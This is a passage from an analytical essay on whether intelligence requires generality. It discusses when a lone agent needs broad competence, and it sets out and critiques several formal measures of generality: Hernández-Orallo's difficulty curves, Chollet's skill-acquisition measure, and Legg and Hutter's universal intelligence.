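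Bruiger (2021) makes the same distinction in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, observing that solving a problem is a different skill from finding or defining one worth solving. A small experiment suggests that an agent can be good at solving problems without being good at finding them. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a language-model agent set its own tasks and solved them very well, but the tasks changed a great deal with the wording of its instructions and tended to be common ones from its training data. These are informal observations of one system. Inventing tasks also differs somewhat from what the caretaker has to do, which is to realise that she has a problem, such as a burst pipe.

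### Does the chain end in a single agent?

The third step requires that some agents face problems nobody chose for them. Bruiger's contrast between organisms and tools gives a reason to think such agents exist. In his view, a tool has only the intelligence of its designer or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf because it depends on its surroundings to stay alive and what happens there matters to it. He adds that challenges differ depending on whether nature, another agent or the agent itself sets them. An examiner normally sets questions that candidates have had some chance to prepare for, but nobody has checked whether the caretaker's problems are fair.

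Bruiger defines intelligence biologically, as the ability to survive, so every living thing has some. He expects natural selection to favour automatic, specialised behaviour where conditions are stable, and general intelligence only where they are not. On his account, an agent that nobody chooses problems for can therefore still be narrow, as many animals in narrow niches seem to be. His contrast supports the claim that such agents exist, but not that all of them need breadth.

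Another argument that machines are never at the end of the chain is that people have to switch them on. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automated car factory in which a person's only job is to press a button. One day the robots find that a part is missing, make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the design. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to adapt, because they only carried out a program that already allowed for it. AI systems depend on people to activate them and give them a purpose, whereas an organism can receive a stimulus and choose whether to respond.

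Calderonio is mainly interested in who is responsible for what a machine does, and his argument shows less about the need for breadth, because starting an agent is different from choosing its problems. If someone switched on a robot at the weather station in autumn and came back in spring, the robot would have faced the same unsorted problems over the winter as the caretaker. An employer had likewise hired her and sent her there. She is an ultimate agent because nobody sorts problems for her as they arise, and she will stop being one as soon as the radio works.

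A more serious difficulty is that the chain may be circular. Suppose a plumber takes his cuts to a nurse, and the nurse calls the plumber about her leaks. Each chooses problems for the other, but nobody chooses problems for the pair. Together they face an unselected range of problems that neither could cope with alone.

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) describe a brilliant composer who writes symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. They call him a "Fragile Genius", someone who does something very impressive but depends on others to keep going. They think most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since few modern people could find food, build a shelter or treat an injury without their society's knowledge and technology. They deny that this dependence makes people less intelligent. In their view, dividing up the work allowed humans to develop quantum mechanics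 and aeronautical engineering.

The third step is therefore true of a whole society but often false of its members. *Extended Intelligence* goes further and treats intelligence as a property of an agent in a context, and only for particular tasks. On that view, the composer is no less intelligent for having someone else cook his dinner, because the cook is part of the context in which he works. But it also implies that he might not count as intelligent in another context, such as the weather station. An individual can do without breadth only while the group is within reach, and he still has to know which member to ask for help. Whether a group of specialists can manage without any general member is a separate question.

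### How unsorted is the world?

Wang's account of intelligence is built around the fourth step, that the world does not sort its problems. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the agent has no procedure that is sure to solve the problem, and resources are insufficient when it can't afford to carry out such a procedure, usually for lack of time. He breaks this down into three conditions:

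- The agent is *finite*. It can process and remember only so much, and has to manage that capacity itself.
- It works in *real time*. A new task of any type may arrive at any moment, and a solution loses value as time passes.
- It is *open*. There is no limit on what a task can be about, provided that the agent can perceive it or understand the language it comes in.

*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) states two consequences, that nobody can specify the content of the tasks before building the system and that one task may interrupt another. The caretaker's night meets all of these conditions. She has one pair of hands, her injury interrupts her plumbing work, and nobody gave her a list of possible emergencies when she took the job.

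Wang designed a reasoning program called NARS to work under these conditions. New tasks keep arriving, so it can't finish reasoning about every one. It divides its time among the tasks according to priorities that it revises with experience, much as the caretaker must decide whether to close the valve or bandage her hand first. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) adopts Wang's assumption for another system, AERA, but objects that NARS treats time as a side issue, which would make it hard to use where timing matters.

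Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, develops Wang's definition and goes further towards the conclusion that agents need breadth. One heading in his commentary reads "Novelty Demands Generality". He contrasts artificial intelligence, which deals with problems its creators choose, with natural intelligence, which deals with problems in the physical world. Even an hour's walk through a city involves so many interacting details that nobody could work out every response in advance and store it in a table. A general agent has to deal with what it meets without "calling home" to ask its makers for help.

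His definition also requires adaptation to be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or somebody else can impose any extra condition on a task, such as washing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. This makes it harder to prepare for tasks by listing them. A caretaker who has practised repairing pipes may never have practised doing it one-handed and before the water freezes.

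But novelty does not always require breadth. Nearly every long game of chess reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and Deep Blue handled new positions well because they were all problems of one kind. A city walk is also full of new details, but most call for the same few skills. An agent needs breadth when the new problems differ in kind. How often they do depends on the *task distribution*, or how often each kind of problem arises in the agent's setting. Thórisson himself says that novelty is a matter of degree, and that today's situations are in many ways similar to yesterday's.

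Wang similarly says that in a fairly static environment, a fixed way of responding, which he calls "instinct" in animals and "computation" in machines, is usually simpler and more efficient than intelligence. In a completely unpredictable environment neither works, because past experience is no guide. Intelligence is better only where the environment changes, but not too fast. So the statement that the world does not sort its problems is too general. Some environments present the same few kinds of problem year after year, and a specialist can live there without anyone choosing its problems.

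### Can the agent avoid problems it can't solve?

The fifth step assumes that the agent must deal with whatever problems arise. An agent with limited abilities could instead accept only the tasks within its range. Wang considers this alternative when he compares his view with that of Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer who described how people make reasonable decisions with limited knowledge and time. Wang's assumption rules the alternative out, but it describes the working conditions under which he thinks intelligence is needed and isn't evidence that real agents can never refuse a task.

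A tool can safely refuse a task because a person will take it over. Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of a computer with a full disk. When someone tries to save another file, that person decides what to delete. An agent with nobody to turn to still faces the consequences of whatever it refuses to do. If the caretaker declines to deal with the burst pipe, the water keeps coming. If she leaves the crate in the snow, she will still be short of batteries.

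Postponement is more useful. The pipe needs attention within the hour, but the crate can wait for weeks. If the caretaker puts off everything that can wait, she will have fewer problems to solve that night, and a few may go away by themselves. But to judge which ones can wait, she needs to know a little about plumbing, injuries and supplies, even if she is an expert in none of them. McCarthy found this kind of judgement missing in expert systems, which usually didn't recognise the limits of their competence. Recognising danger in many fields takes some breadth, though much less than being competent in all of them.

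The caretaker could also prevent problems by changing her surroundings. If she had drained the unused pipes in autumn, fewer would have burst, and a station without running water would have no pipes to burst. When an architect makes such changes, the architect is doing the matching described in the second step, and the caretaker can safely be narrow as long as the design suits the conditions. When she makes them herself, she has to foresee several kinds of trouble, so she needs breadth in autumn, though she then needs less of it in winter.

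This does not hold for every agent that simplifies its life. A shellfish fixed in one place avoids most of the world's variety without foreseeing anything. Crosby and Shevlin call such a creature a "Resilient Idiot" because its simple goals and stable environment let it thrive on simple strategies. The breadth an agent needs depends as much on its goals as on its surroundings. A broken wind gauge is a problem for the caretaker only because she wants to record the weather as well as stay alive until spring. An agent can reduce the breadth it needs by wanting less, but a caretaker who gave up on recording the weather would be less useful to an employer who wanted those records.

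### How much does one failure cost?

The argument also assumes that failing at an unfamiliar problem is bad enough to matter. Suppose the caretaker will meet 100 problems over the winter, and has a 99 per cent chance of handling each one, independently of the others. If any failure would kill her, her chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. But if each failure loses her only a hundredth of the winter's value, she can expect to lose just 1 per cent of it.

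| Share of problems the agent can handle | Chance of surviving 10 problems, if any failure is fatal | Chance of surviving 100 | Chance of surviving 1,000 | Expected value kept, if each failure costs only its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 99.9% |

Small gaps in competence therefore matter a great deal when failures are fatal and the agent has to last a long time, but the agent can leave them alone when failures do little harm. Most real settings are somewhere in between. If only one in ten of the problems the caretaker can't handle is fatal, her risk of death is 0.1 per cent per problem, and her chance of surviving 100 problems rises from 0.37 to about 0.90.

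How much a failure matters can depend on whose point of view one takes. Bruiger remarks that a self-driving car need only be as reliable as people require, not foolproof. A company with a thousand delivery robots can lose one, or 0.1 per cent of its fleet, and buy another. The caretaker can't spread her risk in that way. The owner's ability to spread risk is one reason narrow machines can be good investments even though none would last long alone.

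The survival figures also depend on the problems being independent. Suppose there are 100 stations, each with its own caretaker and the same number of problems. At 99 of them the caretaker can handle every problem, and at the last she can handle none. Together the caretakers still handle 99 per cent of the problems, but 99 of the 100 stations survive instead of about 37. A specialist in a stable setting is in much the same position as a caretaker at one of those 99 stations. She needs luck to be in the right place, but she doesn't need it again for each problem.

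Breadth improves an agent's chances only if it increases the share of problems the agent can handle. If 99 of every 100 problems at the station were burst pipes, a plumber who could fix nothing else would have the same 99 per cent success rate as a good all-round handyman. A poor all-rounder who succeeded at only 80 per cent of everything would do worse than the plumber, whether or not failures were fatal. Breadth therefore helps most when the problems are spread across many kinds.

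The kind of problem an agent can't handle also matters. Suppose one caretaker can handle everything except injuries, which make up 1 per cent of her problems and are fatal if untreated. Another can handle only 90 per cent of her problems, but the rest are harmless, like the misdelivered crate. Over 100 problems, the first has a 0.37 chance of surviving. The second is certain to survive and loses about a tenth of the winter's value. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that an ultimate agent must be able to deal with every common kind of danger than to think that it must be good at most things.

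### Does the agent need skills, or only the ability to learn them?

The argument doesn't distinguish between skills the caretaker already has and skills she could acquire. For Wang, intelligence is the capacity to acquire skills. He gave NARS few skills and meant it to learn the rest from experience. In an online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), he quotes an earlier statement he co-wrote, which describes a general system as one with the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". By that standard, the caretaker would not need to know any plumbing when she arrived. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also requires a generally intelligent system to change itself when its environment changes, and says that present systems still rely on people for this.

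But an agent can't always get the proper experience in time. Suppose problems come in 20 kinds, and the caretaker always fails at the first of each kind and succeeds at every later one. She fails at most 20 times, whether she faces 100 problems or 1,000. In 1,000 problems that is at most 2 per cent, so the ability to learn is nearly enough if failures do little harm and the kinds recur. But if the first failure of some kind is fatal, as it could be with heavy bleeding, she can't learn from it the way she can learn from mistakes in managing the station's stores.

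Wang's definition does not remove this difficulty, because he counts an agent as adapting when it makes reasonable use of its past experience, even if the future differs from that experience and the agent fails. An agent could therefore be intelligent in his sense and still die. The fifth step of the argument is about whether the agent succeeds, and adapting in Wang's sense is not enough for that.

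A caretaker can make up for some of the skills she lacks by reasoning from what she already knows. Thórisson points out that people who have never seen rollerblades can still dismiss a salesman's claim that his pair lets the wearer pass through walls, because they know enough about solid objects and footwear. Similarly, a caretaker who has never repaired a pipe may know that the water comes from a tank, and that closing the valve below the tank should stop the flow. That may prevent the worst of the damage and give her time to learn how to repair the pipe.

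In other settings an agent needs existing skills and hardly any ability to learn. Bees navigate by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a record of their own movements, so if one method fails they can use another. Crosby and Shevlin call an agent this well equipped a "Resilient Expert", and they think one could exist with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. If the kinds of problem at the station never changed, a caretaker with a complete enough set of routines could manage every winter without learning anything new.

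The argument therefore holds for an agent that can't get help, faces many kinds of problem that it can't refuse or prevent, and could be ruined by some failures. Such an agent needs enough existing competence to survive its first encounter with each common danger. If new kinds of problem keep appearing, it also needs adaptability, because it will eventually meet one that none of its routines fits. A specialist can do without most of this for as long as its employer is reliable, its habitat is stable or its mistakes do little harm.

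## Is generality a separate property from skill?

The caretaker at the weather station needs some competence in handling every common kind of danger. Many writers on AI would add that no amount of skill at one thing, or of independence, would give her that range, so evaluators must assess generality separately from skill and autonomy.

Whether generality is a separate property from skill depends on what "separate" means. We can infer little about an agent's range from its skill at chess, and even its average skill over many tasks doesn't determine how general it is. Yet its generality consists only of what it can do, or learn to do, at one task after another. Average income and inequality are related in much the same way. Two countries can have the same average income and very different degrees of inequality, so nobody can work out one figure from the other, but both figures come from the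 same list of incomes.

### Generality as the shape of a curve

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who gave the maze puzzles to 496 people, devised a measure that treats capability and generality as two features of one curve. An evaluator calculates them in four steps:

1. Give every item in the test a difficulty, *h*, starting from zero. At each level of difficulty, find the share of items the agent solves, and plot that share against difficulty.
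2. Find the area under the curve. This is the agent's *capability*, Ψ.
3. Find the mean difficulty of the items the agent solves, *H*, giving every level of difficulty equal weight. The *spread* is *S* = √[Ψ(2*H* − Ψ)].
4. Divide 1 by the spread. The result is the agent's *generality*.

The formula for spread compares the agent with one that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. For that agent, the mean difficulty of the solved items is half the capability, so 2*H* − Ψ and the spread are both zero. Any other agent with the same capability has missed some easy items and solved harder ones instead, which raises the mean and therefore the spread.

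Suppose a test has items with difficulties from 0 to 10. A steady agent solves every item up to difficulty 5 and none above it. A patchy agent solves half the items at every difficulty. The table adds two more agents.

| Agent | Capability (Ψ) | Mean difficulty of solved items (*H*) | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: solves everything up to 5 | 5 | 2.5 | √[5(5 − 5)] = 0 | Unlimited |
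| Patchy: solves half of the items at every level | 5 | 5 | √[5(10 − 5)] = 5 | 0.2 |
| Upside-down: solves only the items above 5 | 5 | 7.5 | √[5(15 − 5)] ≈ 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Perfect: solves everything | 10 | 5 | √[10(10 − 10)] = 0 | Unlimited |

The first three agents would each score 50 per cent on an ordinary test with the same number of items at each difficulty level. But the steady agent would be much easier to rely on, because its failures are predictable. If it can solve a problem, it can solve every easier one. "Capability" here means the area under an agent's curve, so the patchy and steady agents count as equally capable even though the patchy agent solves half of the hardest problems and the steady agent solves none.

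An agent can also gain capability without gaining generality. If an agent solves every item up to difficulty 4 and half of the items from difficulty 4 to 14, its capability is 9, but its spread is 5, the same as the patchy agent's.

The two measures are not fully independent, because an agent's capability limits its spread. On a test with a maximum difficulty of 10, the spread can't exceed √[2Ψ(10 − Ψ)], where Ψ is capability. This limit is about 7.1 for a capability of 5, about 4.2 for a capability of 9, and zero for a perfect agent, whose capability is 10. Enough success across the whole test therefore makes an agent general, but no amount of skill at one task does.

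### People, rats and programs

To compare tests with different scales, the researchers also calculate a normalised generality. It is 1 for the steady agent, 0 for the patchy one and −1 for the upside-down one. They find that capability and generality are only sometimes correlated.

| Test | Who took it | Correlation between capability and normalised generality |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | 0.03 |
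| Continuing or completing a series of letters | 48 people | 0.36 |
| Recognising distorted pictures | People, macaque monkeys and six neural networks | 0.92 |
| Sorting iris flowers by species | 419 computer programs | Negative on one scale of difficulty |

In the mazes, knowing how capable someone was gave almost no information about how general they were. About 13 per cent of the participants did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. The researchers suggest that some of them may have relied on a trick that worked only in certain mazes, such as always staying near the middle.

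Twelve computer systems were also tested on the letter series. Two of them, which looked for regular steps through the alphabet, were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method but failed at simpler ones that followed another rule.

The researchers warn that their set-up alone may have produced the high correlation for pictures, because the range of difficulty was small and they pooled the results of 1,472 people into a single curve and those of five monkeys into another. People were the most general group in that test, and tended to be more general than animals and machines in the study as a whole. In an older test based on simple artificial environments, however, the machines were more general. All of these machines date from 2021 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current AI.

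The most puzzling result came from ten rats that had to tell a new odour from one they had smelled before, while the number of odours to remember rose to about 70. Most of the rats had low generality, because their success hardly depended on how many odours there were. This may only mean that the number of odours is a poor guide to what a rat finds difficult. It doesn't mean that each rat specialised in certain smells.

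### What the measure leaves out

The formula can make a very weak agent look very general. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applies it to the 2015 World Computer Chess Championship, using each opponent's final score as the difficulty of beating it. Fridolin had the lowest capability of the nine programs, at 0.62, and the highest generality, at 2.28. The winner, Jonny, had a capability of 7.25 and a generality of 0.64. A program that loses almost every game has a small area under its curve, which leaves little room for spread, and the formula treats low spread as high generality.

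The same thing happens with extreme specialists. Suppose 1 per cent of a test's items at every difficulty level, from 0 to 10, are about chess, and a chess program solves all of those and nothing else. Its capability is 0.1 and its spread is about 1, so its generality is also about 1. That is five times the generality of the patchy agent, which can do half of everything. Normalising helps only partly, because it gives both agents zero. Generality in this sense measures how success falls off with difficulty, and an evaluator has to read it alongside capability to learn anything about range.

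The measure also can't detect gaps in subjects that the test leaves out. If a fifth of the easy items are about plumbing, an agent that knows no plumbing will solve at most 80 per cent of them and its curve will show the loss, but its curve can be perfect if the test has no plumbing items. All the programs in the championship were specialists by everyday standards, but the formula ranked them from more to less general. A highly general chess program was one that beat weaker opponents and lost to stronger ones. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about programs written for IQ tests, which can achieve "generality inside the test" while being narrow outside it.

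A further weakness is that the result depends on the scale of difficulty. Suppose one agent solves half of the items from 0 to 4 and nothing harder, so its spread is 2. Another solves everything up to 7 and half of the items from 7 to 10, so its spread is 1.5 and it counts as more general. Replacing each difficulty *h* with *h*²/10 keeps the items in the same order and doesn't change what either agent solves. But the spreads become 0.8 and 2.55, so the first agent now counts as more general.

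Which program was most general also depended on the measure of difficulty in a test with real data. In the iris test, programs classified 150 flowers by the length and width of their petals and sepals. When the researchers based difficulty on how many similar flowers belonged to other species, one kind of decision tree was the most general program. When they based it on how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify each flower, a different kind of program was the most general.

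If the items stay in the same order of difficulty, changing the scale cannot make the steady agent look patchy. But that order may differ between people and machines. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, so a calculator's curve would look very odd if difficulty were based on human failure rates. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer scales based on the items themselves or on the resources needed to solve them, where those are available. The measure shows that capability does not determine generality, but any particular generality score depends on the choice of items and scale.

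### Skill that somebody else paid for

A difficulty curve shows what an agent can do but not how it gained that ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that an evaluator has to know both, because developers can use built-in knowledge, which he calls *priors*, or training data to raise a system's skill as much as they like without making it any more intelligent.

Deep Blue's skill at chess came mostly from knowledge that IBM's engineers built in. Data can also produce skill. For example, a program could store situations from a video game, each with a good response. Given a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and give the same response. With enough records, it could become excellent at any game for which its makers can generate unlimited examples, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those it has stored. The program is a more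 practical version of Block's table of conversations, because it needs only a dense sample of situations instead of all of them.

Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of matches. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

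Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that work for other things too. A machine's skill may instead come from the abilities of its engineers. Chollet concludes that success at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range. Psychologists can also separate skill from generality in experiments. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* uses one score for how well an agent does the task it is shown doing and another for how well its program would do, on average, over a space of possible inputs.

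Adding more tasks to a test doesn't help if the developers know what they are, so Chollet, like Armstrong, wants tasks that nobody has prepared the system for. To measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, he uses a formula with this structure:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill reached × expected value of (generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the *scope*. The expected value covers the different courses of training the system might go through, and a course that doesn't bring it up to the required skill adds nothing. The other three quantities are all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough:

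- *Priors* are the share of that solution the system already contains before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives in training. A slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times uses up more experience than one that needs it once.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing after someone combines the initial system with the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if doing well in training is already enough.

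Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The quick learner needs experience of 0.3, and the slow one needs 0.8. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the quick learner a score of 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the slow one a score of 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A third system contains the whole solution from the start. Its priors are 1 and it has nothing left to generalise, so it scores zero even if it is the best in the world at the task. Deep Blue would be close to this case at chess.

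No procedure can find the length of the shortest program in every case, so evaluators can only approximate this measure. Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC as a first attempt. The measure clearly separates skill from adaptability, but it does much less to separate skill from breadth. A program that could learn any board game in an hour would score highly over board games, even if it could learn nothing else. Chollet accepts that every score applies to a particular scope, and he recommends comparing systems only over tasks that all of them can learn. Such a comparison can't show which system has the wider range, so evaluators still have to measure breadth separately.

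Learning and breadth are connected, however, because learning can reduce the storage that broad competence requires. Hernández-Orallo considers a system that stores a ready-made solution for every task, where a task's difficulty is the length of its shortest solution in bits. There are 2*ʰ* possible solutions of length *h*, so storing all of them up to 10 bits takes about 18,000 bits, up to 20 bits about 40 million, and up to 30 bits about 62 billion. A learner can be far smaller, though it needs time and data to find each solution. The calculation overstates the storage needed because it assumes that the solutions have nothing in common, whereas someone who can close one valve can usually close another. But it suggests why very broad competence is hard to achieve by storage alone.

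Skill that comes from training data or built-in knowledge is still useful, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the goal is only to perform a particular task. His objection applies to systems that must handle situations their developers didn't plan for, because developers can't supply data or knowledge for a task they haven't thought of.

### Three robots and three sports

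Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence. They call generality "independent" because it doesn't assume that a fixed list of tasks captures everything worth testing, or that success comes from a real, hidden trait called intelligence. They don't use the word to mean that generality is separate from skill.

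Dhar and colleagues give the example of three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for the best average performance across all three sports, and herranking of designs by that average yields a robot whose abilities transfer between them. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot excels at both but fails at polo. The third tries to give his robot a general "athletic intelligence" that would make it skilled at every sport, but he fails because the sports make incompatible demands. Dhar and colleagues conclude that people can pursue generality without believing in a fixed list of tasks or a hidden trait that produces every skill.

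The contest isn't quite fair, because the successful engineer trained for polo and the one with the list did not. A list of all three sports would have worked equally well. They also make the failure of athletic intelligence sound more certain than it is. They say no finite set of numbers could represent it, but three would do, one for the robot's skill at each sport. Those numbers would hardly be a single trait, which is perhaps the real objection.

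Their conclusion doesn't depend on the robots, though. An evaluator can average an agent's performance over many tasks without explaining why it succeeds, but still has to choose and weight the tasks. Success at different tasks may be correlated because the tasks make overlapping demands, as Dhar and colleagues point out, so even a strong correlation doesn't prove that a single trait explains it.

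None of this makes generality independent of skill. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance across tasks, which is an average of skills. Like a score on *g*, this average can be the same for a robot that is fairly good at all three sports and one that excels at two but can't play polo.

They recognise that an average hides such differences and go on to adopt the difficulty curve, with generality again defined as 1 divided by spread. But their formula for spread is different. It measures how widely an agent's successes scatter around their own mean difficulty:

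*S*² = ∫ (*h* − mean)² × (share solved at difficulty *h*) d*h*

For the agents in the earlier table, this gives a spread of about 3.2 for both the steady agent and the upside-down one, 6.5 for the patchy agent and 9.1 for the perfect one. So an agent that can do only the easy half of the test and one that can do only the hard half count as equally general, and the agent that can do everything counts as the least general. The earlier formula doesn't have this problem because it measures how far an agent departs from solving the easy items first.

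Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on more tasks gives a more reliable estimate, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Adding questions about the same tasks is no substitute for adding tasks. Watching a robot play handball for ten thousand hours would give a very precise estimate of its skill at handball but almost no information about its skill at polo.

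### Autonomy without range

Autonomy might seem a more promising source of generality than skill, since an agent that acts without supervision has to cope with more by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat the two as separate dimensions. They describe an AI agent by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5. They rated four systems:

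| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot that can also use tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Two researchers judge the Waymo car to have more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but less generality. They judge AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to have the same autonomy, though AlphaGo plays a single game and Claude 3.5 Sonnet works in several fields. These are judgements about four older systems, not measurements, but they are hard to dispute in broad terms, since a car can drive itself across a city and still be unable to translate a letter.

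The dimensions are less separate than they appear in the table, because the autonomy scale partly measures breadth. At level 1 a system can carry out a single task by itself, at level 2 a range of tasks, at level 3 the majority, and at level 5 all of them. A fully autonomous car could be completely narrow if "all" means every task in the system's domain, but if it means every task that might come up, full autonomy would require great generality by definition.

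The scale of generality also partly measures skill, since its lower levels refer to "mastery" of a task or group of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also cite Morris and colleagues, who define breadth as the range of tasks at which a system reaches a target level of performance. Judging breadth this way requires setting the target first, because an assistant might reach a beginner's standard at a thousand tasks but an expert's at only three.

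Waymo's car can be highly autonomous despite its narrow range of tasks because people limit what it has to deal with. It only has to drive, a passenger chooses the destination, and the car can contact remote staff for help with unusual situations.

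## How wide must the range be, if no agent can do everything?

A self-driving car needs only a narrow range of abilities because people limit the situations it faces. An agent without that help needs a wider range, but no agent can have an unlimited one. From this, some researchers conclude that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. If they are right, intelligence can hardly require generality, since people are intelligent without it.

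### LeCun against Hassabis

The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which he said humans are terrible at because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

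Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. He called a system general if it could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He also pointed out that people have invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

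LeCun repeated his argument in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika. If people had general intelligence, he said, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. But this confuses generality with capability. Losing to the gadget shows that people don't play chess very well, but they can still play it, and they can do many things the gadget can't. Chess would count against human breadth only if being able to do a task meant doing it as well as the best machine. By that standard, hardly anyone can multiply, because machines do it better.

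Hassabis's theoretical argument has the opposite fault, because it makes generality too easy to achieve. An ordinary office computer can run any program if it has enough memory and time, but it can't play chess until somebody installs a program that plays or learns the game. A patient person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's instructions by hand without knowing why any of the moves were good. Both are only following a procedure, which is much easier than finding the right one. The Boeing 747 is better evidence of human generality, because people had to work out how to build it.

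LeCun and Hassabis may disagree less than they seem to. LeCun told Manyika that machines will undoubtedly match human intelligence in every domain one day, and that he objects to the word "general". He is right that no system can solve every problem, but Hassabis did not claim that any could.

### A score over every possible environment

The idea of universal intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent's score depends on the following:

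1. The agent and an *environment* take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one simple environment, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward if it is right. Other environments might reward it for winning at chess or solving a puzzle.
2. The agent's *value* in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. This is always between 0 and 1.
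3. The environment's *complexity*, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer the program is for, so Legg and Hutter choose one, called the *reference machine*.
4. The environment's *weight* is 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The agent's universal intelligence is the sum, over every environment that a computer could simulate, of weight times value:

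universal intelligence = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

Legg and Hutter could not give all environments the same weight because there are infinitely many. They gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. Agents that expect simple patterns score higher under this weighting.

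Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but describing chess takes a fairly long program, so that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude learner that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. They were less sure about people, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they thought some learning programs might score about as well. They also didn't mind how an agent earns its score, so Block's enormous table of answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

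*Universal Intelligence* therefore treats breadth as a matter of degree. Goldfeder and colleagues reject its definition as unfeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could have strong abilities across all computable environments. That would be a fair objection if the definition required a perfect score. But a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it, and an agent can score higher than Deep Blue without doing well everywhere.

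### Who chooses the weights?

A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets full marks in the first environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that gets half marks in all three scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), or about 0.44. If the first and last weights are swapped, the generalist's score stays the same but the specialist's falls to 0.125, so the generalist now ranks higher.

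| Agent | Value in each environment | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Neither agent has changed, but the generalist now scores more than three times as high as the specialist.

Changing the reference machine can have this effect. A programming language with a built-in command for chess could describe the game in a few bits, which would give chess a large weight and raise Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter knew that the order of agents could change in this way, but they pointed out that switching machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. They expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be small if the machines were simple. However, each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a difference of two bits can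 turn 1/2 into 1/8, and a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

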